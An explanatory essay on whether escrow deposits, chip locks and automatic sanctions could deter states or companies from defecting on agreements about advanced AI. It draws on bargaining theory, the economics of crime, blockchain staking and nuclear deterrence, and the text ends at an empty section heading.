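# Can any escrow outweigh a winner-take-all prize from advanced AI?

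## What is escrow meant to do in an agreement about AI?

Escrow puts something of value beyond its owner's reach, to be returned or forfeited under rules fixed in advance. A house buyer, for instance, pays a neutral agent, who releases the money once the seller has handed over the deed. Some researchers have suggested using escrow in agreements about artificial intelligence. A government or company would hand over a deposit, which might be money, other assets or a stock of AI chips. It would get the deposit back if it kept the agreement and lose it otherwise.

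These agreements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. (Superintelligence means AI far beyond that level.) Several American companies openly aim to build such systems, and whoever gets there well ahead of the rest might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on all rivals and keep doing so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries, Patell and Guest (2026) think it far from clear that AI could deliver this. But they point out that the fear alone could do damage, because a government that expects a rival to win might develop AI recklessly to keep up, or attack before the rival gets there.

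Rivals could all prefer an agreement to an unrestrained race and still not trust one another to keep it. Each would have a reason to defect, meaning to break the agreement, openly or secretly, to get ahead. That reason grows with the prize, which is how much more an actor gains by winning the race than by keeping the agreement.

### Promises without a court

Two companies that sign a contract can rely on the courts to enforce it. Schelling (1980) notes in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a classic on bargaining between adversaries first published in 1960, that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. This right in effect gives a firm the power to make a promise. A firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because its partners could not hold it to its word.

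Governments mostly lack that power in their dealings with each other. Oye (1985) argued in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that because no authority stands above them, they cannot guarantee that they will keep their word, even where cooperation would leave everyone better off. The standard model of this problem is the Prisoners' Dilemma. In the AI version, each side's first choice is to race ahead while the other holds back, followed by joint restraint, then an open race, and last, holding back alone. If the two sides face this choice only once, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so they end up in an open race, which both like less than joint restraint.

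Yet governments do sign arms treaties and tariff truces, and many of these last. One explanation is that they are self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps them out of its own interest. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) showed that a party walks away if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of carrying on. Suppose an agreement is worth 2 a year to a government that discounts the future at 5% a year. All the future benefits are then worth 40 today (2 divided by 0.05), so the government will pass up a breach that gains it 30 and commit one that gains it 50. Nobody outside the deal assesses damages or imposes a penalty. In a later version, *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, Telser (1987) stressed that the injured party can respond to a breach only by ending the agreement once it finds out.

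Schelling describes a way to make future payoffs count for more when someone is tempted to cheat. Two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays too, and each is tempted to let the other pay first and then keep their own money. If they split the sum into many small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and whoever cheats gives up all the other's later payments. This works only if the bargain can be divided into steps, none of which decides the outcome by itself.

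To prevent cheating, the prospect of future dealings must also be worth more than the best single chance to cheat, and sometimes it is not. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009), a survey of research on the subject, calls such a chance a "golden opportunity" when the gain from cheating is so large that losing future dealings no longer deters anyone. In these cases, it starts to make sense to ask for security up front.

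### Hostages

Hostages are the oldest form of such security. Schelling suggested that students of diplomacy, who were used to thinking of peace in terms of trust and good faith, could learn from the ancients and from criminals, who had to make agreements work without either. They exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass to show that the wine was not poisoned. He saw the nuclear "balance of terror" as an exchange of hostages on a vast scale, since each side leaves its whole population within reach of the other's weapons.

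Hostages need not involve threats. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguished credible threats, by which one side tries to pre-empt an advantage over a rival, from credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship. He thought credible commitments were arguably more fundamental to study, and hostages in his sense are common in ordinary business. Raub gives the example of an employer who pays for a new employee's training and fears that the employee will take it to a competitor. If the employee buys a house near the office, leaving becomes expensive, so the house serves as a hostage even though no contract mentions it.

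Raub's simplest model shows how much security is enough. One party must decide whether to trust another, who can then honour that trust or abuse it. If the second party gets 50 by honouring the trust and 110 by abusing it, it will abuse it. The first party foresees this, so there is no deal. But suppose the second party can post a hostage, something it loses if it abuses the trust. If the hostage is worth more to it than 60, the difference between the two payoffs, it does better by honouring the trust, and the deal goes ahead. In this model an honest party loses nothing by posting even a huge hostage. Raub finds that implausible, and notes that real hostages tend to be of limited value.

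This calculation depends on how much the hostage is worth to the party who would lose it. Its value to the holder is separate and can even do harm. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman imagines a buyer who pays a cash deposit on a delivery of rice. The seller may then be tempted to keep the cash and sell the rice to somebody else. A hostage that is valuable to the giver but useless to the holder creates no such temptation. AI chips do badly by this standard because almost any government would like more of them. That seems a good reason to have the holder destroy forfeited chips rather than keep them.

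Friedman also retells two stories in which a hostage failed to secure a promise. In Norse myth, the wolf Fenrir lets the gods tie him up only if the god Tyr lays a hand in his mouth, as a guarantee that they will free him if he cannot break loose. They do not free him, and Tyr loses the hand. Fenrir has misjudged how badly the gods want him bound. In the English civil war of the twelfth century, John Marshall, who held Newbury Castle against King Stephen, promised to surrender if no relief came within three days and gave his son William as security. He used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons, but Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat.

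Stephen's scheme failed because the hostage was worth less to John than Stephen had supposed and because Stephen did not carry out the penalty. Schelling worried about the first problem in a Cold War setting. He thought there would be hardly any chance of an American surprise attack if every American five-year-old spent a year at kindergarten in Russia, but he wondered whether the Russians could be sure of that. A deposit must matter to the side that makes it, and the other side must be able to see that it does. Automation is meant to address the second problem, the failure to carry out the penalty.

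### Deposits, chip locks and automatic sanctions

For AI, Patell and Guest find computing power the most promising deposit. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest have in mind a commitment not to use advanced AI to threaten another state's survival, but the mechanism would be the same for a commitment to stop developing it. Because the United States could still use the chips, they could stay in escrow indefinitely. If they had to be returned on a set date, the United States could keep its commitment until then and break it the day after.

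A chip lock is a mechanism in or around an AI chip that stops the chip from running, or limits what it runs, unless agreed conditions are met. It takes away the means to defect without changing the penalty for defecting. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for any step that makes it difficult or impossible for a party to break its promise. If such a lock worked perfectly, the size of the prize would not matter, because nobody could obtain it. The hardware may need several more years of development.

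Sanctions can also follow automatically from a rule, without a fresh decision. Patell and Guest cite the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. Any participant could notify the United Nations Security Council of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution by a deadline to continue the relief. A failure to agree, which in most diplomacy means that nothing happens, would therefore restore the sanctions. A version for AI might cut the power to a country's military data centres when sensors detect that the country has launched a first strike. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on deals between great powers, goes further. It describes a possible arrangement in which each side installs AI-controlled systems that would damage that side if it cheated, and the sides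 inspect each other's systems to confirm that they work.

The same hardware can play more than one of these roles. A lock on AI chips can remove the means of breaking the agreement by preventing the chips from ever running a forbidden project. It can also serve as a penalty by shutting the chips down after their owner has broken the agreement, but this works only if the owner values the chips more than what it gained by breaking it.

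### When a penalty deters

How large must a penalty be? The usual answer comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, set aside theories of criminal character and assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better by it than by anything else they could do with their time. What they expect depends on the chance of conviction and on the punishment that follows. Carried over to escrow, and for a party that cares only about averages, the condition is:

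*p* × *D* > *G*

A party that defects gains *G* and, with probability *p*, forfeits a deposit worth *D* to it. Its average net gain from defecting is therefore *G* − *pD*, and it complies when this is negative. This condition assumes that a defector keeps its gain even when it loses the deposit. If the other side could also undo the gain, a smaller deposit would be enough.

Suppose a party places a deposit worth 100 in escrow. Inspectors detect 80% of breaches, and the human authorities who must then decide on forfeiture go through with it half the time. The chance of forfeiture is 40% and the expected penalty is 40, so a party that stands to gain 60 will defect. If a mechanism replaced the human decision and triggered forfeiture whenever inspectors detected a breach, the expected penalty would rise to 80. That would deter a party that stands to gain 60, but it would fall far short of deterring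 one that stands to gain 1,000.

The authorities would hesitate because, by the time they have to act, the breach has happened and punishment may hurt everybody. Schelling observed that if a threat leaves room for judgment, both sides will share an interest in finding a way out. He also noticed that a penalty held by a third party can be renegotiated. A house buyer who has bet a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 seems committed, but the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. An automatic mechanism has no such discretion to bargain over, provided that nobody has built in an override. Patell and Guest are undecided about overrides because one might let a very powerful state escape its punishment, but a false alarm could be disastrous without one.

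In the example, automation has the same effect as doubling the deposit to 200 and leaving the humans in charge. It may have a greater effect on some parties. Becker showed that if offenders respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in its severity, they must have a taste for risk. Studies he cites of seven American felonies generally found that offenders do respond this way. Nobody knows whether governments in an AI race would do the same.

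But automation only makes the penalty more certain once a breach is detected. It does not raise the 80% chance of detection or make the penalty larger. Even with perfect detection, the expected penalty would be only 100, the full deposit. To deter a gain of 1,000 at the 80% detection rate, the deposit would have to be worth more than 1,250. A bigger deposit also makes mistakes more expensive. If the mechanism had a 2% chance of misfiring against a party that had kept its word, that party's expected loss would be 2 on a deposit of 100 and 25 on a deposit of 1,250.

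Schelling touched on the extreme case of a nation known to be on the threshold of an "absolutely potent" weapon for surprise attack. He wrote that such a nation might have reason to renounce the weapon, if it could find a way, because its enemy would otherwise be tempted to strike while it still had a chance. Escrow might be one way to do that. If the first to build far superior AI could dominate everyone else, could a government or a company put anything in escrow that it would value more than that dominance?

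## Why might no deposit be large enough?

There are four reasons to doubt that any deposit could outweigh the prize. Nobody can deposit more than they own, and the prize may be worth more than that. The winner might become so rich that it no longer missed the deposit, or so strong that it could take the deposit back. A party that expects to become much stronger also has trouble making promises it will still want to keep once it is. These objections rest on different assumptions, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

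### More than anyone owns

Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they cannot pay the damages a court awards against them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability just like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, since it can never lose more than the $100 million. In Shavell's model, if the law holds people liable for every accident they cause, those with few enough assets take no care at all.

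A party can't deposit more than it owns. Even if it deposited everything and inspectors were certain to catch it, it would still defect for a sure gain worth more than the deposit. In practice, governments and companies could deposit far less, because they need most of what they own to keep running.

This limit is real but easy to overstate. Shavell was worried about people whose assets fall short of the *harm* they might do. A deposit only has to outweigh what the defector *gains*, so it might still prevent an AI race that threatens the rest of the world with losses beyond anyone's means. In Shavell's model, people who take proper care under a negligence rule owe nothing if an accident happens anyway. This gives them a stronger incentive to take care, and they will do so even when their assets fall somewhat short of the harm. Escrow resembles the negligence rule because a party that keeps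 its word gets its whole deposit back.

The ceiling also matters less when the prize is uncertain. A party sure to win a prize larger than its deposit would come out ahead by defecting, however cautious it was. But suppose a company has deposited everything it owns, worth 100, and defecting would forfeit all of it for a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 1,000. On average it would gain 200 and lose 100, so a company that cared only about averages would defect. But it would have a four-in-five chance of ending up with nothing, and many boards would refuse that bet. So a deposit far smaller than the prize could deter a cautious party, but not one that felt sure of winning or one with the taste for risk that Becker inferred from studies of criminals.

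*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) examines two ways the law deals with people who have too little to lose. It can require them to own a minimum amount before they take up a dangerous activity, or to buy insurance, which could add someone else's money to the deposit. Shavell warned that such rules may wrongly keep out people with few assets, though for frontier AI many would count the exclusion of thinly funded developers as a benefit. But a minimum doesn't increase the most that the richest governments and companies could deposit, and they are the most likely to win.

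An ally or insurer could post extra money on a government's behalf, but this would deter the government only if it minded the backer's loss or expected to have to repay it. A country that expects to dominate its creditors has little reason to worry about repaying them. Insurance can even weaken the incentive to behave, since Shavell found that customers have less reason to be careful when insurers cannot observe how careful they are.

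A party may also have more to lose than it can deposit. In Schelling's account of nuclear deterrence, the hostages were whole populations, which no government could put in escrow but which it presumably values more than its money.

### A deposit that loses its value

Money that matters to a government today might hardly matter once that government has far superior AI. Patell and Guest treat this as part of what they call the power shift problem, in which incentives that constrain the United States now may not constrain it after AI has made it much richer and stronger. If a country deposits 5% of its annual income and its economy then grows tenfold, the same deposit equals only 0.5% of its annual income.

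Patell and Guest tentatively suggest two remedies. A country could deposit things that would stay scarce even in an AI-driven economic boom, such as prized historical artefacts, but it is hard to imagine a government giving up world dominance to keep them. Alternatively, the deposit could grow with the economy so that it stayed at 5% of income, but the country would have to keep paying in as it grew stronger, and could stop at any time.

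A government could avoid later payments by placing a large stake in its own country's AI companies in escrow at the start, since the stake would rise in value with the boom. But that government could also pass a law cancelling the shares. The winner can easily get back any deposit that keeps its value because it is tied to the winner's economy.

How much this objection matters depends on when a government decides whether to defect. Patell and Guest discuss a promise about how the United States would *use* dominant AI, so the temptation to break it would come once the AI exists, when the deposit may already look small. A government that has promised not to *build* such AI must decide much earlier. If inspectors catch it building and the custodian (whoever holds the deposit) acts at once, it loses the deposit at today's value, and it stays poorer if its project fails. The loss of value is therefore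 a weaker objection to an agreement against building than to a promise of good behaviour afterwards. It still applies to a government that is confident of success, because that government can expect its future wealth to cover the forfeited deposit.

### Taking the deposit back

A winner might not have to forfeit the deposit. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive United States could attack the custodian with the same military capabilities it was using against its adversary. Their partial answer is for the custodian to destroy the deposit as soon as it notices an attack. The United States would then have to strike the adversary and the custodian at the same time, which is harder than striking the adversary alone.

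Destroying the chips would stop the winner from getting them back, but a country with the best AI and a booming industry could make new ones, so the deposit would be worth less to it. The custodian might also be afraid to destroy the property of a country that might soon be able to overpower it. Making the destruction automatic would help. So would early detection, because a country that has only just begun a forbidden project could not yet overpower anyone.

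### Deposits that already execute automatically

Cryptocurrencies provide some evidence on how automatic deposits work in practice. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that strangers keep up to date without relying on a bank or a court. In Bitcoin, "miners" compete to add each new batch of transactions, called a block, by doing enormous amounts of computation. Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, abandoned this method in 2022. Its participants, known as validators, now lock up coins as a stake and vote on the correct state of the record, with votes weighted by stake. If a validator cheats, for instance by voting for two conflicting versions of the record, the offence is visible in the votes themselves, so the software can confiscate part or all of the stake without needing inspectors.

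Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, calculated what security costs in systems of this kind, starting with the case in which nobody forfeits anything. Anyone may join, so people keep joining until their combined costs equal the rewards that the system pays out. An attacker who musters a majority can rewrite the record and, for example, spend the same coins twice. To do this it must outspend all the honest participants for as long as the attack lasts, and the system is secure only if that costs more than the attack is worth. Since the honest participants' costs equal their rewards, this sets a minimum for the rewards:

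*reward per block* > *V* / (*A* × *t*)

Here *V* is the value of a successful attack, *A* is the attacker's size relative to all honest participants combined, and *t* is the length of the attack in blocks. Suppose an attacker needs 1.5 times the honest participants' computing power for ten blocks. Bitcoin's miners have earned about $250,000 per block in recent years. At that rate the attack would cost $3.75 million, so it would be profitable for anyone who could steal more than that.

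The formula implies that if an attack becomes 1,000 times more attractive, the system must spend 1,000 times as much to stay secure. In some of Budish's scenarios, that spending exceeds the output of the world economy. The problem may be worse than the formula implies, because the attacker also collects block rewards, which cover all of its costs under conditions ideal for the attacker. Ordinary law enforcement is far cheaper, since one police force can protect many banks and the threat of prison can deter robberies without anyone being imprisoned.

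Forfeitable stakes make an attack much more expensive. Budish estimates that an attacker who loses its capital, and not just its running costs, pays perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. A deposit that honest parties get back can therefore provide much more security than the same system could buy with running costs alone. But the stake must still be worth more than what an attacker could take, so it has to grow in proportion to that amount.

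Confiscation also has a limit that resembles the recovery problem. Budish and two computer scientists showed that a system like Ethereum's can punish an attacker and spare honest participants only if the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the total stake. The network must also be reliable enough to catch the attacker before it can withdraw its coins. An attacker with more than two-thirds in effect controls how the system rules on violations, and Budish concludes that the system then needs an outside source of trust, such as the law. In an AI agreement, the party that most needs deterring is the one that might become strong enough to overrule the mechanism, and there may be no outside law to call on.

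Still, the comparison leaves out some of what could deter cheating on an AI agreement. Validators can be anonymous, so their stake may be all that others can take from them. Governments and large companies are known to their rivals and have trading partners and reputations to lose, so a deposit would not have to be the only deterrent. However, a secret AI project leaves no trace in a public record, and nobody knows what it might win.

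### Promises from the side that is getting stronger

The deepest of the four objections comes from research on war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some peaceful settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers was that a rising state cannot bind itself. It would promise its rival good terms forever to avoid a war today, but once it is stronger, nobody can stop it from demanding more. The rival foresees this, and if its expected decline is large enough relative to the costs of war, it will do better to attack while it still can.

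In this account, neither state has misjudged the other's strength or motives. The declining state need not expect an invasion, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept. Fearon's example was the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody thought Iraq would go on to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled much of the world's oil would have had a great deal of leverage over the United States.

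Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a simple condition for when this happens. Two states share a territory that yields a steady income. War would destroy a fraction *d* of that income for good and give the rest to the winner. The rising state's chance of winning a war is about to go up by Δ and will then stay there. If both states care enough about the future, bargaining is sure to break down when:

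Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the war destroys.

Suppose the territory yields 100 a year, war would destroy a fifth of this, and the rising state has a 40% chance of winning a war today. By fighting now, the declining state can expect 60% of the remaining 80, or 48 a year. If the rising state's chance is about to reach 60%, it will soon be able to demand 48 (60% of 80), leaving 52 for the declining state, which therefore prefers peace. But if the chance is about to reach 90%, the rising state will be able to demand 72, leaving 28. Even if the rising state hands over the whole 100 in the first year, a patient declining state will choose an average of 48 every year over 28 in each year after the first. It will prefer war whenever the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by more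 than 25 percentage points.

Powell's later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, describes the rising side's difficulty as a kind of "liquidity constraint". The rising side can offer at most everything there is to share today, plus whatever it would still have reason to hand over once strong. This limit is close to the wealth ceiling, though the argument for it is different. Powell notes that anything that increases what a party can credibly promise eases the problem, and mentions borrowing and foreign aid.

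Escrow could help for the same reason. In the example, the rising state would have to credibly promise its rival 48 a year when it could leave it only 28. If the rising state discounts the future at 5% a year, keeping the extra 20 a year is worth 400 to it, so it would need to deposit something worth more than four years of the territory's entire income. That is a lot, but not obviously impossible for a state with other wealth.

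The type of deposit matters too. Fearon observed that the problem eases if states can reliably transfer the sources of military power between them. AI chips may be such a source. If the rising state kept a large share of its chips where its rival could destroy them, it would have something to lose and less power to use if it broke its promise. Money in a bank account would give it something to lose without reducing its power.

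Powell's condition supports the sceptics only up to a point. If war would destroy half or more of what the states are fighting over, no shift in power is large enough to satisfy the condition. That could protect nuclear-armed rivals, but only if a later war would be as destructive as one today, as the formula assumes. Patell and Guest take a decisive strategic advantage to mean that the winner could attack at practically no risk to itself. It could then demand everything, so a declining state that expected this would get something by fighting now and nothing by waiting. It is unclear whether any government would reason this way about a nuclear war.

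Shifts as large as the condition requires also seem unusual. Powell himself finds that requirement somewhat suspect, partly because a state that sees its position slipping can put more of its resources into arms. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". AI might produce one, but the historical record gives no particular reason to expect it, so the sceptic has to argue for it from what AI could do.

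### What would the United States deposit?

Patell and Guest apply this line of research to AI. In their model, the United States is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a rival must decide beforehand whether to attack. Each side loses *c* in a war. If the rival waits and the United States exploits its advantage, the rival loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*. The United States gains *V*<sub>D</sub> from exploiting its advantage if its government is aggressive, and nothing if its government is restrained.

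The United States can try to reassure its rival by "tying its hands", which means arranging to suffer a cost *m* if it breaks its promise and nothing if it keeps it. The rival can rely on both kinds of government to keep the promise only if:

*V*<sub>D</sub> ≤ *m*

A country must lose at least as much by breaking the promise as an aggressive government could gain from dominance. Patell and Guest derive the same bound for costs that a country pays up front and recovers through good behaviour, a category in which they include escrow. The bound is in effect Becker's condition when detection is certain.

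In this model, a deposit has to work by making dominance unprofitable. A cheaper deposit meant to show good intentions would generally fail, because an aggressive government would copy any gesture that a restrained one was willing to make. The aggressive government has even more reason to avoid an early attack, since it hopes to exploit its advantage later. The exception is an aggressive government so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight at once, and even then the required cost rises to at least *V*<sub>D</sub> + *c*.

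Governments usually bind themselves by staking their reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments normally punish bad faith in later dealings, but they would have little hold over a country that no longer needed them. Escrow has the advantage here because the party that breaks its word loses something concrete, whether or not anyone disapproves.

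The government that makes the deposit may also change before it is tempted to break its promise. Elections bring in new leaders, and existing ones may grow more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. If *p* is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, the rival holds back only when *p* ≤ *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>. If the rival would lose 20 from a war and 100 from a defeat, it would tolerate a chance of up to 20%. This calculation assumes that an aggressive government will break the promise, but a deposit worth more than that government's gains would restrain it too. So the type shift problem seems to be mainly a reason to make the deposit large enough to restrain even the worst government that might plausibly come to power.

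The proposal is still only a sketch. An independent third party would hold money or other assets, and a host country would hold AI chips, but Patell and Guest do not name a host or say how large the deposit should be. They think a deposit that is too large would be politically impossible and one that is too small would not deter an aggressive government, and they leave open whether any amount avoids both problems.

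Patell and Guest also lack a fully satisfactory rule for returning deposits other than chips. Chips could stay in escrow indefinitely. Money or other assets might go back a fixed time after American AI reached an agreed level, which would give other countries time to negotiate or catch up without binding the United States forever. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today, and they are not sure that it should.

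### Rivals who are not certain

Patell and Guest's main reply to the sceptic is that the model assumes the hardest case. A real adversary may doubt that AI can deliver a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. The adversary may also expect any American lead to be temporary. Patell and Guest argue that the United States would then need to do much less to reassure the adversary, because it would only have to keep the adversary's fear below the level at which war looks worthwhile.

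Suppose an adversary puts the chance that such an advantage is possible at 70%, the chance that the United States gets it in that case at 60%, and the chance that the United States then uses the advantage at 60%. Multiplying these gives a danger of about 25%, just above the 20% at which the adversary in the earlier example would attack. Lowering the last figure from 60% to 47% would bring the danger below 20% and prevent the war. A deposit could do that by restraining some of the governments that might come to power in Washington, even if it could not restrain the most ambitious.

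This seems right as an answer to the danger of a preventive attack, but it helps less with an agreement not to build dominant AI, because the parties must also worry about one of them wanting to defect. Doubt about whether the prize exists makes defecting less tempting. But governments and companies will not all have the same doubts, and the most confident of them is the most likely to defect. If it believes that it will win and that winning brings lasting dominance, its rivals' uncertainty does not reduce the deposit needed to hold it back.

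## Would winning the race give lasting control over rivals?

The objections to escrow matter most if the prize is enormous. If winning the race brought only a few years of faster growth and better weapons, many governments could find something to deposit that they valued more. The strength of the objections therefore depends largely on whether far superior AI would let its owner dominate everyone else, and for how long.

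The usual definition of a decisive strategic advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014): advantages great enough for "complete world domination". This definition doesn't specify how long the domination must last. Patell and Guest also require that the winner can keep its position indefinitely, so a lead could meet Bostrom's definition but not theirs.

### From a lead to dominance

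The path to dominance starts with AI that can do AI research. Better AI helps build better AI, so progress speeds up in what many researchers call an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this feedback working through better software, better chips and greater capacity to make chips. It also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least a 50% chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

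A small lead could then become a large one. Suppose one country builds AI that speeds up its research tenfold, and its rival does the same six months later. By then the leader has made progress that would once have taken five years. It might use that progress to design new weapons, break into the rival's networks or build up its industry, until it could disarm the rival.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang write that a state with a "strategic monopoly" through AI could reshape world affairs on its own terms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this line. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that even a temporary lead could become a durable one.

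Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, name two conditions for the winner to gain lasting control over rivals. The leap in military capability must be very rapid, or rivals will keep pace with projects of their own. AI must also undermine nuclear deterrence, or the loser could still threaten to destroy the winner's cities.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that anyone will get far enough ahead. They find it plausible that AI at level 30 would dominate AI at level 15 but not at level 29, whereas people who favour racing seem to imagine a level that dominates every lower one, even the one just below it. If they are right, reaching a level first would achieve little unless the leader was also far ahead, and rivals can prevent that by stealing its models, training their own on its outputs or sabotaging its work. On a common five-level scale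 of cybersecurity, AI companies are at about level 2 or 3, and only the top level would stop a determined operation by a powerful state. An intelligence explosion might extend the lead faster than rivals could close it by theft, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI.

Theft has limits, however, because a stolen model doesn't come with the leader's data centres. If the leader can run ten times as many copies, its research could still pull ahead. In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by their computing power for adapting and running AI.

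### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, asks whether the leading country could become dominant through growth alone, without attacking its rivals or breaking any international norms.

Suppose two countries of equal size follow the same growth path, but one is a year ahead. If both grow by a steady 3% a year, the leader stays 3% richer. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap in wealth widens even though the rival is still only a year behind. Once economies on this path double every year, the leader is twice as rich as its rival, and once they grow tenfold every year, it is ten times as rich.

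Davidson suggests that one country could end up with more than 99% of world output. In the two-country example, this would require economies to grow about a hundredfold in a single year, though slower growth would be enough if the lead were longer. Davidson also considers the possibility that the leader pulls further ahead by claiming resources in space. Trade and the spread of technology could help the others catch up. According to a report by RAND, an American research institute, if AGI resembles earlier technologies, rivals will imitate it and the early advantage will fade, so the main uncertainty is how quickly. But if AGI differs from them in certain ways, a leader could entrench its position permanently.

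In the essay, Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader from pulling ahead. It is unclear how much power such wealth would give the leader. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the economic output of North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, yet they have had little success making it do anything it strongly opposes.

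### Escaping nuclear retaliation

A nuclear-armed state can deter an attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive to devastate the attacker. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined whether AI could change this in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025). On the 80,000 Hours podcast, they said an attacker could escape retaliation by destroying all the other side's weapons in a first strike, disabling the networks that carry the order to fire, or shooting down whatever the other side launched.

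Submarines are probably the hardest target for a first strike. They move quietly through tens of millions of square miles of water that blocks radar, and they are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might find them by combining sonar with magnetic readings and satellite images of their wakes. But the attacker would need to find all of them at once, because a single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender could also confuse the search cheaply by playing recordings of a submarine underwater. AI could help more with finding missile launchers that travel by road, though netting and decoys would make this harder.

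Missile defence would have to be almost perfect. Suppose one submarine escapes and fires 200 warheads, and the defence has a 99% chance of stopping each. If these chances are independent, there is still an 87% chance that at least one warhead gets through. At 99.9% per warhead, the chance is 18%. Winter-Levy mentions that the United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

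Attacks on command networks are harder to assess, because nobody outside a few governments knows how vulnerable these networks are. Winter-Levy sees cyberattacks as the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker here. Yet some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built the Dead Hand system to retaliate automatically.

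Fearon's work on rising states supports the sceptics of escrow, but in the Perry World House collection he argues that AGI is unlikely to let anyone escape retaliation. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb the enemy had already smuggled in, and smugglers already get huge quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders. A first strike would also depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together, and Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. Patell and Guest report that a forthcoming study by Coates also finds a decisive strategic advantage unlikely, for technical reasons.

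One objection is that these are the obstacles people can foresee. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon replies that if we allow AI any ability that physics permits, we can imagine endless threats and have no way to guard against them. That is a fair complaint about how to make policy, but it doesn't show that AI couldn't gain these abilities.

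Still, a first strike has to look safe to the person who orders it. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. A superintelligence could be right about this and still not be believed. (A president whose AI had been right about everything else for a year might be easier to persuade.)

Retaliation protects only the states that can retaliate. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AGI on the battlefield might seize territory from opponents without nuclear weapons. The winner of the race could therefore dominate most of the world's countries even if it could not dominate its nuclear-armed rivals.

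### Retaliation as a price

The threat of retaliation works rather like a huge deposit, and a government that wanted victory badly enough might still risk it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a condition for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

Here *V* is the value of victory, *I* is the cost of the attempt, π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, and *D* is the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't. Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. With a 50% chance of success, *V* must exceed 1,020 for a strike to be worthwhile. At 90% the threshold falls to about 122, and at 99% to about 20. AI could therefore make a first strike much more tempting even if some risk of failure remained.

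*Strategic Preemption* holds that an AI race is different because whoever gets AGI first dominates absolutely and the loser cannot retaliate. But its model assumes this outcome rather than deriving it. If Fearon is right, the winner would still have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation.

Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought on how much damage would be too much. Most academics hold that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, since the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. The other school, whose approach has long been American policy, sees an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If the second school is right, AI could give its owner considerable leverage well before it made a perfect first strike possible, because the owner's threats would become more credible.

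### Could AI make a first strike affordable?

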